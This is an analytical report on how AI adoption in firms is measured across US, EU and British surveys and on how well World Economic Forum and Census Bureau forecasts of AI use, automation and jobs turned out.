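The American figures for 2018 and 2019 come from the Annual Business Survey. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 2018 edition, which covered 850,000 firms, and found that fewer than 6% used any of its five AI-related technologies. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18%. In the 2019 edition, about 3% of firms used AI, and those firms employed about 13% of workers.

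The first edition asked about 2017 and the second about 2016 to 2018, so the lower figure in the second does not mean that AI use halved. The difference looks like another effect of listing technologies, because only the 2018 questionnaire asked about the five technologies separately. Researchers using the Annual Business Survey also left out businesses that answered "do not know", while the Bureau keeps them in its BTOS percentages. Leaving them out of the December 2025 figures would raise the BTOS rate from 18% to about 20%.

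McKinsey's adoption figure fell from 58% to 50% in 2020, when McKinsey changed its definition of AI use. The fall seems unlikely to mean that one in seven of the organisations using AI had stopped using it.

No fixed ratio converts McKinsey's figures into official ones. McKinsey's rate was about eight times the American official rate in 2018, about 15 times in 2023 and about five times at the end of 2025, after the BTOS wording changed. But McKinsey's figure and the EU's moved at similar times, staying roughly flat between 2021 and 2023 and then rising quickly.

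The EU series comes from Eurostat and covers firms with at least 10 employees. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the yearly figures, and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives 2025 adoption rates ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. A forecast about "European companies" could therefore look very accurate or very inaccurate depending on where the forecaster's respondents were based.

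Surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms, including Eurostat's, seemed to show the opposite. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute the mismatch to the narrow question in the American firm survey, the BTOS. They note that several early papers wrongly took its low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures the share of businesses with at least 10 employees that use one or more AI technologies. That share rose from about 12% in autumn 2023 to 35% in June 2026, and was 49% among businesses with at least 250 employees, according to UKTN (2026), a technology news site. The British rate for large firms is not far above the 40.7% in BTOS, and some of the difference is probably because the British question is about specific technologies.

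### A rule for choosing

The first step is to find an adoption figure based on the same question as the forecast. A forecast about AI in production should be scored against later use of AI in production. If respondents made the forecast by ticking technologies on a list, the later survey should use the same list. BTOS makes this easy because the Bureau asks about present and expected use in the same words, so anyone can check its forecasts against its own later results unless the wording changed in between.

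The adoption figure should also be weighted to match the prediction. A prediction that most companies will use AI should be scored against the share of firms that use it, which depends mainly on small firms because they are the most numerous. If the prediction is that most people will work for companies that use AI, the figure should weight firms by employment, so large firms count for more. Scoring a prediction that most workers will use AI themselves requires a survey of workers.

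| What the forecast was about | Where to look | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | BTOS, old wording | 10% (September) |
| US firms using AI for any business function | BTOS, new wording | about 18% |
| US employees whose firm uses AI for a business function | BTOS, employment-weighted | 32% |
| US employees whose firm uses any AI technology on a list | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% |
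| US workers who use generative AI in their job | Real-Time Population Survey | 41% |
| Organisations like those in McKinsey's surveys | The next McKinsey survey | 88% (mid-2025) |

If it is unclear which of these a forecast refers to, scoring it against a single figure gives false precision. The half-of-all-companies prediction was about firms, so BTOS is the closest match for the United States, and by that measure the prediction was about 32 points too high. If "companies" meant the kind that answer McKinsey's surveys, the prediction was 38 points too low. A fair assessment would include both errors and explain which reading seems more natural.

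The final consideration is intensity of use, which matters most where adoption is nearly universal. McKinsey's adoption rate rose by only one percentage point between 2025 and 2026 and has little room left to rise. Over the same year, the share of AI-using organisations that said they were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. The 2026 figure is equivalent to about 39% of all respondents, less than half the headline adoption rate.

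Other measures of intensity are lower still. Only 12% of American workers in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work every day in the week before they answered. Of the firms in BTOS that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. In Britain, the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 while the number of adopters nearly tripled, according to TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*. Spending also varies widely in Ramp's data, where the median adopter spends $12 per employee per month on AI and the median among the top 1% spends $7,401, according to TechInformed.

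## How forecasts made between 2015 and 2020 turned out

The chief executives PwC surveyed were forecasting one year ahead. Forecasts for five or ten years ahead are harder to score because surveyors change their questions in the meantime and the technology may develop in ways respondents did not imagine.

The forecasts below have passed their deadlines, appear in the surveyor's own publications, and either concern AI and automation or come from the same questionnaire as a forecast that does. The list includes some that have no usable score. All of them come from the World Economic Forum, so they show one organisation's record. Consultancies also made long-range forecasts about AI in those years, which may have been more or less accurate.

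### The 2015 tipping-points survey

In March 2015 a World Economic Forum expert council asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when 21 "tipping points" would arrive, and received 816 responses. For each tipping point, respondents could say it had already happened, pick a range of years up to "20+ years", or answer "never". The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports the share of respondents who expected each one within ten years, labelled "by 2025", and the average expected year.

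Each item's score is the percentage of respondents who were right, but 816 answers about the same event are not independent tests of foresight. If driverless cars fall short of expectations, for example, hundreds of respondents are wrong for the same reason.

Driverless cars did fall short of the forecast. In the survey, 78.2% of respondents expected them to make up a tenth of all cars on US roads by 2025. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent company, had 3,067 robotaxis in December 2025, according to EVMagz, an electric-vehicle news site citing data Waymo submitted to the US road-safety regulator. Americans own more than 250 million cars and light trucks, so a tenth would have been over 25 million, about 8,000 times Waymo's fleet.

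Adding Waymo's competitors hardly changes this. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reports that Waymo had 577 vehicles in Texas and Tesla had 42 when the state published its first official count in May 2026. Waymo's share is higher when measured by trips, since a robotaxi works all day while most private cars sit parked. But Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Sherwood News' *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so its share is still far below 1%. Only about 22% of the respondents were right not to expect driverless cars to reach a 10% share by 2025.

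In 2015, 45.2% of respondents expected the first "AI machine on a corporate board of directors" by 2025. On 2 October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. Two weeks after the announcement, it took part in its first board meeting, chaired by the prime minister (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025).

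The fund claimed only to be first in its region, so another company may have done this earlier. Either way, the event happened by the end of 2025. That fits the Forum's wording, "by 2025", although SKAI's appointment came seven months after a strict ten-year period from March 2015 would have ended.

It is unclear whether SKAI has any real influence. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, writes that it can vote on the fund's strategic and financial decisions, but one vote among several may not change any of them. Fergana News, a news outlet covering Central Asia, asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt. Sammartino, a critic of the 2015 survey, had predicted in *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology* that somebody would appoint an AI director, mainly for company PR. However, Sammartino thought the survey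 was too cautious about cars and that the driverless share might pass 50%.

The survey item specified only a seat on a board, so it technically came true. Most respondents had not expected this by 2025, so as a group they did not predict it correctly.

In the survey, 75.4% of respondents expected AI to perform 30% of corporate audits by 2025. This forecast cannot be scored reliably because the Forum did not define "performed". The true share could be high if searching ledgers for odd entries is enough, but it is probably close to zero if AI has to plan the audit, judge the evidence and reach the opinion without a human auditor.

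"The first robotic pharmacist in the US", which 86.5% of respondents expected by 2025, has the same problem. Some hospital pharmacies already had robots picking and packing medicines in 2015. Either those robots count and the event happened before the survey, or the forecast requires a machine that also makes the pharmacist's judgements.

Two predictions outside AI were clearly wrong. No company sells an implantable mobile phone, which 81.7% of respondents expected by 2025, and people worldwide do not make more trips by car sharing than in private cars, which 67.2% expected. Another prediction, that blockchains would "store" 10% of global GDP, doesn't quite make sense, because GDP is a year's output, which can't be stored.

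Four of these items have a clear outcome, and the only one that came true was the AI director, which respondents had thought the least likely of all 21. The type of forecast matters, because one organisation can put an AI system on its board by announcing it, while driverless cars would need millions of buyers to make up a tenth of American cars. Four items are too few to show that the outcomes respondents thought less likely were generally the ones that happened.

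### What dropping the "never" answers did

The World Economic Forum left out everyone who answered "never" when it calculated the average years. It disclosed this in the report and printed the "never" shares in an appendix, but the averages are easier to quote. *6 Amazing Technologies* (October 2015), a post on the Forum's website, offered them as "dates for your diary".

For driverless cars this made little difference, since only 1% said never. For the AI director, 30.5% said never, so the average of 2026 describes only the other 69.5%. The Forum considered giving "never" an arbitrary value, such as 50, but judged this less sound. If that means 50 years, the average becomes:

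(0.695 × 11 years) + (0.305 × 50 years) ≈ 23 years, or 2038

The Forum was right that the 50 is arbitrary. A median would have avoided the problem, because it only requires ranking the answers, with "never" last. The median respondent expected the AI director after 2025 and expected driverless cars to reach a tenth before the end of 2025.

The published averages don't show this difference. Both tipping points have an average date of 2026, even though 78% of respondents expected the driverless-car one by 2025 and only 45% expected the AI-director one by then. A minority who gave very late dates must have made the driverless-car average later, while the AI-director average is earlier because it leaves out the "never" answers.

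The forecast date of 2026 was right for the AI director, though by luck, and wrong for driverless cars. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles on 4 November 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

### How much work machines would do

The Forum's *Future of Jobs* surveys allow a better test. Employers estimate the share of work at their companies that machines do now and the share machines will do a few years later, so each edition can be used to check the forecasts in earlier ones.

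For *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), the World Economic Forum surveyed 313 large companies that together employed more than 15 million people. Most of the respondents were heads of human resources. They estimated that machines and algorithms accounted for 29% of the hours spent on tasks and would account for 42% by 2022. The Forum's press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), forecast a share of more than half by 2025, and Daily Sabah's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018) reported the exact figure as 52%.

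| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly technology, 30% humans and technology combined | About a third for each, and a third mainly humans, by 2030 |

The forecast for 2022 can be checked most directly, because the Forum collected the answers for its 2023 edition in 2022 and 2023. Employers put the share at 34%.

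signed error = 42 − 34 = +8 points

realisation ratio = (34 − 29) ÷ (42 − 29) = 0.38

error of the no-change forecast = 29 − 34 = −5 points

Employers correctly predicted that machines would do more work, but the increase was less than half of what they expected, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

By the 2020 edition, machines' share had risen by only 4 points in two years, when a straight path to 42% required 6.5. Yet the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) stated that a central finding from 2018 "continues to hold", namely that humans and machines would spend equal time on today's tasks by 2025. This was a generous reading, because the forecast of machines' share in 2025 had dropped from 52% to 47%, putting them behind humans instead of ahead.

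By 2023, the new forecast also looked too high. It had machines' share rising from 33% in 2020 to 47% in 2025, or 2.8 points a year. On a straight path, the share would have risen by 8.4 points in three years, to 41.4%. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) put it at 34%, a rise of 1 point, or 12% of the expected increase. The error at that stage was +7.4 points.

This was a progress check two years before the deadline. The employers had not forecast steady progress, and companies often spend years preparing before they automate much. But reaching 47% on time would have taken another 13 points in two years, and employers in the 2023 survey didn't expect anything like that. They forecast 42% by 2027, 5 points lower and two years later than the earlier forecast.

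### How reliable are the employers' estimates?

All of these outcomes are executives' estimates too. Nobody measured the work, and it is not obvious how to. If a computer sorts a million invoices in a minute, that could count as one minute of machine work or as the months a clerk would have needed. A head of human resources who answers "34%" is probably estimating from a general impression.

The wording of the World Economic Forum's 2023 question adds to the confusion. It asked what proportion of the time spent on each task "cannot be automated" and therefore falls to humans. Read literally, the question is partly about what machines could do, but the Forum reported the answers as what machines were doing. If employers took the question literally, they would have given a higher figure for machines, and the true shortfall would be larger.

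The mix of companies surveyed also changed. The survey covered 20 economies in 2018, 26 in 2020 and 45 in 2023, when it included 803 companies. If the newcomers used less automation than the earlier participants, they would have held the average down even if every company was automating more, which could explain some of the shortfall. The Forum concluded that businesses were automating more slowly than they had anticipated, and did not attribute the result to its sample.

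In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), employers divided work into three categories instead of two. They reported that people did 47% of tasks mainly by themselves, technology did 22%, and a combination of the two did 30%. The 22% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 34% for automation, because the old question had no category for shared work and employers had to divide it between people and technology.

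The two forecasts for 2025 can't be scored precisely because the outcome depends on how much of the shared work counts as machine work. The outcome is 22% if none of it counts and 52%, exactly as forecast in 2018, if all of it does.

| How much shared work counts as machine work | Outcome | Error of the 2018 forecast (52%) | Error of the 2020 forecast (47%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | +30 points | +25 points |
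| Half | 37% | +15 points | +10 points |
| All | 52% | 0 points | −5 points |

Half seems the most natural choice, and it gives an outcome of 37%, a believable rise from 34% two years earlier. If the outcome was 37%, both forecasts were too high, and a 2020 forecast of no change would have been off by only 4 points. But using half is a guess, and employers answered before the forecast year began, since the Forum published this edition on 7 January 2025.

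### Jobs, skills and adoption

The World Economic Forum's best-known numbers are about jobs, and they are much harder to check. In 2018 it estimated that by 2022 the changing division of labour between humans and machines might displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million. The surveyed companies had predicted 0.98 million jobs lost and 1.74 million gained. The Forum scaled these figures up roughly 76-fold to cover large firms' non-farm workers, and advised readers to treat the results with caution.

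Employment data for 2022 can't show whether the forecast of 133 million was right, because statistical offices count jobs but don't record which ones a new division of labour created. The pandemic also disrupted employment in the middle of the forecast period.

The Forum's estimate of the net change in jobs went from +58 million in the 2018 edition to +12 million in 2020, −14 million in 2023 and +78 million in 2025. These totals aren't directly comparable, because the Forum changed the countries, occupations and causes it included. The 2025 total includes 35 million more farmworkers, while the 2018 estimate left out farming altogether. Each total therefore reflects that edition's method more than employers' view of automation.

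Employers' plans for their own staff are easier to check. Nearly half of the companies surveyed in 2018 expected automation to shrink their full-time workforce by 2022, and 43% of those surveyed in 2020 expected technology to reduce theirs by 2025. Testing these forecasts would require the same companies to report later whether they had cut jobs and whether technology was the reason, since a company that cut staff in 2020 may have done so because it lost its customers during the pandemic.

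The forecasts about skills have no measured outcome to compare them with either. In 2016 employers expected 35% of workers' skills to face disruption in the coming years, according to the World Economic Forum's *Skills outlook*. That figure was 42% in the 2018 edition and 44% in the 2023 edition. These percentages measure how much disruption employers expected over the next few years, not how many skills had become useless since the previous survey.

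The employers' forecasts were most accurate for AI adoption. In 2020 the World Economic Forum asked companies which technologies they were likely to adopt by 2025. The share likely to adopt AI ranged from 62% in agriculture, food and beverages to 95% in digital communications and information technology, with a median of 76% across the 14 sectors shown.

McKinsey's 88% for mid-2025 is the nearest match for a group of large international companies, and by that measure the 2020 forecast was about right or a little low. The forecast was 27 to 46 points above the official 2026 rates for firms with at least 250 employees, which were about 49% in Britain and 30% in the United States. The McKinsey comparison deserves more weight, despite its low bar for AI use, because the Forum's companies were much larger than a typical firm with 250 employees.

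### The results together

| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars are 10% of US cars by 2025 | 2015 | 78.2% said yes | About 0.001% | Missed by a huge margin |
| AI on a corporate board by 2025 | 2015 | 45.2% said yes | SKAI joined a board in October 2025 | Happened, at least in form |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits by 2025 | 2015 | 75.4% said yes | No definition of "performed" | No score |
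| First robotic pharmacist in the US by 2025 | 2015 | 86.5% said yes | No definition of "pharmacist" | No score |
| Implantable mobile phone on sale by 2025 | 2015 | 81.7% said yes | None on sale | Missed |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars by 2025 | 2015 | 67.2% said yes | Private cars still far ahead | Missed |
| Machines' share of work in 2022 | 2018 | 42% | 34% | 8 points too high |
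| Machines' share of work in 2025 | 2018 | 52% | 22% to 52% | Probably too high |
| Machines' share of work in 2025 | 2020 | 47% | 22% to 52% | Probably too high |
| Jobs displaced and created by 2022 | 2018 | 75 million and 133 million | Nobody counts jobs by cause | No score |
| Large companies adopting AI by 2025 | 2020 | 62% to 95%, by sector | 88% in McKinsey's survey | About right for very large companies |

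The forecasts that missed tended to overestimate how much would change and how soon. The AI director is the exception, and only because most respondents doubted it. The rows are not independent, however, because three cover the same quantity and six come from a single questionnaire.

### Timing, scale or technology

The respondents were right about driverless car technology. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver, and Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than 14 million trips that year, over three times as many as in 2024.

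The respondents misjudged the scale of the change, which they could have worked out in 2015 without knowing anything about AI. Americans buy roughly 15 million new cars and light trucks a year, so even if every new one had been driverless, reaching a tenth of all vehicles on the road would have taken nearly two years of sales. To reach that share by 2025, driverless cars needed to be in mass production several years earlier.

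The forecast could still turn out to be wrong only about timing, but by many years. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year from 4,000, it would reach 25 million in 12 to 13 years, around 2039. If it kept growing by about 30% a year, roughly its rate between December 2025 and November 2026, it would take more than 30 years. The tipping point would then arrive in the 2050s, too late for the error to be usefully described as one of timing.

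The forecasts about machines' share of work look more like a timing error. In 2018 employers expected machines to do 42% of work by 2022, and in 2023 they expected the same share by 2027. The 2018 forecast will have been right about the amount but five years early if machines reach 42% in 2027, and wrong about the amount if the date keeps moving back. The Forum's new three-way question may make it impossible to determine which happened.

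Adoption seems to be slow mainly because companies are slow to change. In the World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2025, 63% of employers named skills gaps as a barrier to transforming their businesses, 46% named company culture and resistance to change, and 32% named inadequate data and technical infrastructure. The share planning to speed up automation fell from 80% in the 2023 edition to 73% in 2025. These answers cover all kinds of business change through 2030, so they are only indirect evidence about why the older forecasts failed.

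Employers did misjudge one thing, the kind of work the technology would take over. In 2018 they expected machines to do 62% of information and data processing by 2022 but only 27% of reasoning and decision-making. By 2023 they had lowered their expectations for physical and manual work and raised them for reasoning, communicating and coordinating, and they expected machines to do 35% of reasoning and decision-making by 2027. Their view of particular jobs changed even faster. In the 2023 edition they expected moderate growth in graphic design jobs. Two years later, with image generators in wide use, they placed graphic designers just outside the ten jobs they expected to decline fastest.

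The Forum's forecast of AI adoption has the same weakness. Its 2020 questionnaire gave machine learning, neural networks and natural language processing as examples of AI, so the forecast probably looks accurate partly because of chatbots that came later.

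## How well firms predict their own AI use six months ahead

The World Economic Forum's forecasts are hard to check because they looked years ahead, and by the time they could be tested, the Forum had changed its questions and its mix of companies. Forecasts in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) are easier to check because they look only six months ahead and the survey asks matching questions about current and expected use.

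Highfill and Samuels' *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares the share of firms in each industry that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later, from 2023 to 2026. On average, the two shares were within 2 percentage points of each other, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, the bureau's summary of the paper. At first, adoption was slower than firms expected, then it was faster for a short time, and recently it has been close to what they expected. Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve, but they want a longer run of data before they treat it as established.

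The BTOS question about current AI use covers the past two weeks, while the question about expected use covers any time in the next six months. A firm that says it will use AI, tries it in the second month and gives it up in the fourth has predicted correctly, but it won't count as a user at the end of the six months. This mismatch makes the forecasts look slightly too high.

### How good is an error of two points?

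In autumn 2023 about 4% of firms used AI, so an error of 2 percentage points equaled half of all users. At 20% adoption, the same error equals a tenth. A software company that plans to sell to every firm using AI would have a third fewer potential customers than expected if it forecast 6% and found 4%, but 9% fewer if it forecast 22% and found 20%.

An average error of 2 points is less impressive when compared with a forecast of no change. Under the old wording, the BTOS rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in September 2025, or 6.3 points over four half-years. Predicting no change every six months would therefore have been wrong by about 1.6 points on average. The 2-point average can't show that asking firms about their plans was useful, and testing that requires looking at particular forecasts.

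### Late 2025

About 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. Highfill and Samuels found that over 20% expected to use it within six months and that just over 21% did in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. With the figures rounded to 20% and 21%:

signed error = 20 − 21 = −1 point

realisation ratio = (21 − 18) ÷ (20 − 18) = 1.5

error of the no-change forecast = 18 − 21 = −3 points

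The minus sign on the first error is unreliable, because "over 20%" could mean nearly 22%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a forecast of exactly 22% from answers collected around the turn of the year. Those answers were predictions for May to July 2026, when the fortnightly readings compiled by Kent Applied averaged 21.1%. On these figures, firms were about a percentage point too high. Either way, they were much closer than a forecast of no change would have been.

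In a poster about the same Census Bureau research, adoption is "expected to rise to about 22% by Fall 2026". The rate was 24.6% by early October, so scoring the forecast in the autumn would suggest that firms had been too cautious by more than 2 points. But if the 22% came from the turn of the year, the six-month forecast period had ended months earlier, and the score would be based on the wrong date.

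### Autumn 2023

The first forecasts in the series are harder to assess. Bonney and colleagues report that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and 6.3% expected to use it within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports that 3.9% used it a few weeks later. AI use had reached 5.4% by the end of February 2024.

signed error = 6.3 − 5.4 = +0.9 points

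realisation ratio = (5.4 − 3.7) ÷ (6.3 − 3.7) = 0.65

error of the no-change forecast = 3.7 − 5.4 = −1.7 points

Firms overestimated their future AI use, but their forecasts were still more accurate than assuming no change. The difference was small, and the extra questions in the Bureau's first AI supplement, which ran that winter, may have slightly raised reported use. If actual use was 5.0%, the two forecasts were equally accurate.

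Highfill and Samuels give growth rates for the same episode that look quite different from the Census Bureau's. TechInformed reports that firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. The Census Bureau's figures imply expected growth of 70% and actual growth of 46%.

A quarter more than 3.7% is 4.6%, not the 6.3% of firms that said they expected to use AI. The growth rates instead fit a starting share of about 5%, since a quarter more than that is 6.3%. There are at least two ways to get 5%. One is to average across industries and count each equally, which gives extra weight to those that use AI heavily, such as Information, the sector that includes software and data processing, where 18% of firms already used AI. The other is to use a longer period. Across all answers from September 2023 to February 2024, Bonney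 and colleagues' figures imply that about 5.0% of firms used AI and 6.5% expected to, a rise of 30%.

Neither explanation is certain, but both sets of growth rates show that firms' AI use grew less than they expected. Actual growth was a little over half of expected growth using the paper's rates, and about two thirds using the Bureau's.

Large firms seem to have predicted better. In September 2023, about 4.5% of employees worked at firms that used AI, and about 10% worked at firms that expected to be using it six months later. By February 2024, nearly 9% worked at firms that used AI, so the employment-weighted realisation ratio (the actual increase divided by the expected increase) was about 0.8.

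### Five forecasts compared

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected to use it | Using it six months later | Signed error (points) | Realisation ratio | No-change error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | +0.9 | 0.65 | −1.7 |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% | +0.9 | about 0.25 | −0.3 |
| Start of 2025 | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% | about 0 | about 1 | about −2 |
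| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21.1% | +0.9 | 0.78 | −3.1 |
| Late April 2026 | 19.8% | 23.0% | 24.2% | −1.2 | 1.4 | −4.4 |

The outcome of the February 2024 forecast is estimated from later growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that adoption grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year before the Bureau changed its question, which implies a rate of about 5.7% in September 2024. It also reports the forecast from the start of 2025 and found that adoption at the end of June was in line with it.

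Firms' predictions were more accurate than the no-change forecast in four of the five rows. They were less accurate in February 2024, when growth almost stopped just after firms had predicted more of it. The fortnightly readings often move by half a point or more for no obvious reason, so slight differences between the smaller errors may not be meaningful.

The last row is too recent to be in Highfill and Samuels' paper. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) gives the 23.0% adoption rate that firms expected in late April. Six months later, the rate was 24.2% under the Bureau's newly reworded question, or 24.6% in the last survey before the rewording. Firms had underestimated their AI use by 1.2 to 1.6 points. If that continues, there will be a fourth phase in which adoption again exceeds expectations.

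### Are firms learning?

Whether firms' predictions improved depends on how the error is measured. In percentage points, the error was slightly larger in April 2026 than in September 2023. As a share of the firms using AI at the end of the forecast period, it fell from about 17% to about 5%, mostly because more firms were using AI. The three phases could still reflect learning, since managers in 2023 had never bought a generative AI product, and by 2025 many had tried one and found out how long it took to get any use from it.

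Firms' forecasts could also become more accurate without firms getting better at forecasting. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, consistently about 3 points more than were already using it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. If that gap always stays the same, the forecasts will be accurate only when adoption grows by about 3 points in six months.

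Extending the recent trend in a straight line would have predicted AI use about as well as firms did in April 2026. The BTOS rate had risen by 2.5 points in the 22 weeks since mid-November. At that pace, it would have reached 22.8% six months later, and firms expected 23.0%. Neither forecast included the speedup in growth that followed.

One good piece of evidence suggests that firms' answers contain more than the recent trend. Goldschlag shifted the expected rates forward by six months and compared them with the actual rates. In August 2024 the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise, while actual use was still growing at its old pace. Growth in actual use then sped up at the beginning of 2025, about when the firms' answers implied it would, whereas a straight-line projection made in August 2024 would have missed the change.

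Predicting a change in trend is harder and more useful than predicting continued growth. But firms predicted only one such change, and they did not predict the acceleration in the summer of 2026.

### Differences between industries

Errors were much larger in some industries than in the national average. TechInformed reports that late-2025 expectations were too low in professional, scientific and technical services and in finance and insurance. Both sectors are among the heaviest users of AI, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation. According to Goldschlag, firms in these two sectors expected use to rise by only about 3 points in six months, while those in educational services, wholesale trade and manufacturing expected 5 to 6.

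Finance firms may have raised their expectations since. In the survey that closed on 3 May 2026, 33.9% of them used AI and about 39% expected to within six months, a planned rise of 5 points. In the Information sector, 39.7% of firms used AI and about 42% expected to. Among retailers, the shares were about 14% and 17%.

Some of the spread between industries is sampling noise. Goldschlag puts the standard errors for sector figures at 1 to 3 points. If the forecast and the outcome each have a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 2.8:

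√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

A sector that predicted perfectly could then easily appear to be off by 5 points, more than most sectors expected to grow. The Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in AI use in finance between December and early May, although the estimates changed. The claim that finance firms were too cautious may be right, but it rests on a difference the survey can only just detect. A forecaster who needs a number for one industry would do better to average several surveys than to use the latest one.

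### When the total is right and the firms are wrong

A national forecast can be accurate even if individual firms predict their own AI use poorly. Bonney and colleagues cross-tabulated firms' current and expected AI use, using responses from September 2023 to February 2024. Out of every 1,000 firms, about 50 used AI and 65 expected to be using it six months later. Of those 65, 34 already used it, 28 did not, and 3 were unsure whether they did. Another 229 did not know whether they would be using AI.

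The forecast total can be right even if some firms' own forecasts are wrong. Suppose that 65 firms were using AI six months later, as forecast. They could be the same 65 firms that expected to use it. But the total would also be 65 if half of the 28 planned adopters had not started using AI and 14 of the 229 undecided firms (6%) had started or continued using it.

The headline expected rate counts only firms that answer "yes", so "do not know" has the same effect on it as "no". The forecast therefore misses some undecided firms that end up using AI, but it also counts firms that plan to use AI and then don't. The national figure has been fairly accurate, but this may be partly because these two errors offset each other.

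About one in seven firms using AI did not expect to be using it in the following six months, and another 18% did not know. If these firms kept using it, they would have made up for other firms that expected to start but did not.

Rational answers don't guarantee an accurate total either. By Manski's formula, if 6.5% of firms say they will use AI, the share that does could be anywhere from about 3% to 53%. Actual use has been much closer to the predicted share than that. Either most firms were nearly certain what they would do, or the firms that wrongly said yes happened to offset those that wrongly said no.

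The share of firms that correctly predicted their own AI use can be misleading. Most firms in 2023 neither used AI nor planned to, so predicting "no" for every firm would have been right more than 90% of the time. It is more useful to compare the share of firms that had started using AI six months later among those that planned to, those that said no, and those that did not know.

Each firm stays in the survey for about a year, so its forecast of AI use can be compared with its answer 24 weeks later. Boettcher (2024), in *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, lists the individual responses as available at secure federal research data centres. If a random 16% of 1.2 million firms answered each round, about 30,000 would answer both rounds in such a comparison. At the 2023 rate, more than 800 of them would be planned adopters. Nobody seems to have published a firm-level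 study of this kind. Highfill and Samuels compared the shares for whole industries.

Studies that follow individual firms are smaller or measure something else. A Danish project presented in *Who adops AI* surveyed about 2,500 firms a year in 2023 and 2024, but only about 500 took part in both years, too few to reveal much about the handful that planned to start using AI and did not.

In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave some German tax-advisory firms information about automation, which raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. The information made almost no difference to whether the firms advertised jobs between April and August 2025. The researchers treat the change in plans as a sign that actual AI use will follow. They may be right, but job advertisements can't show this, since a firm can buy software without changing whom it hires.

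### Forecasts that are still open

The newest BTOS reading, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%. Six-month expectations that firms reported by the beginning of May can therefore be compared with actual use, but most later ones can't yet. Those from the summer can be checked over the winter.

The October switch to "Super Intelligence" slightly complicates scoring these forecasts. Firms that answered between May and mid-October made their forecasts under the old wording, but the Bureau will measure the outcome under the new one. National readings barely moved at the switch, so it seems reasonable to score the forecasts anyway and note the difference. The first forecasts made under the new wording fall due in April 2027 and will be measured under the same wording unless the Bureau changes it again.

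The summer forecasts will probably turn out too low. AI use rose by 5.5 percentage points between early May and the start of November, while firms had expected a rise of about 3. If firms in mid-July again expected a rise of about 3 points, from 21.5%, their forecast for January was about 24.5%, and adoption had passed that by the beginning of October.

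## What executives say AI has done for their firms

Firms have predicted their own use of AI fairly well, but using AI does not necessarily make a firm better off. Across three surveys from 2025 and 2026, executives reported large benefits when asked about people's work and much smaller ones when asked about sales or profits.

### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" at their firms over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. The possible answers were a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a small fall, and a fall of more than 5%. They asked the same two questions about the number of employees.

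| Country | Reported no productivity effect | Average gain reported, past three years | Average gain expected, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 89% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 91% | 0.24% to 0.29% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 79% | 0.49% | 0.9% |
| All four | 89% | 0.29% | 1.4% |

Most of the firms that saw no effect were using AI. In the same survey, 69% of firms used AI and only 11% reported any effect on productivity, so at least 58% of firms, or more than four in five AI users, used it without reporting one. This is partly because the survey had a low threshold for counting a firm as an AI user.

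The "no effect" answers probably also include effects too small to notice. Few chief executives could tell whether AI had raised sales per employee by half a percent over three years in which prices, customers and staff all changed. If every firm that answered "no effect" had gained 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7%, more than double the published average.

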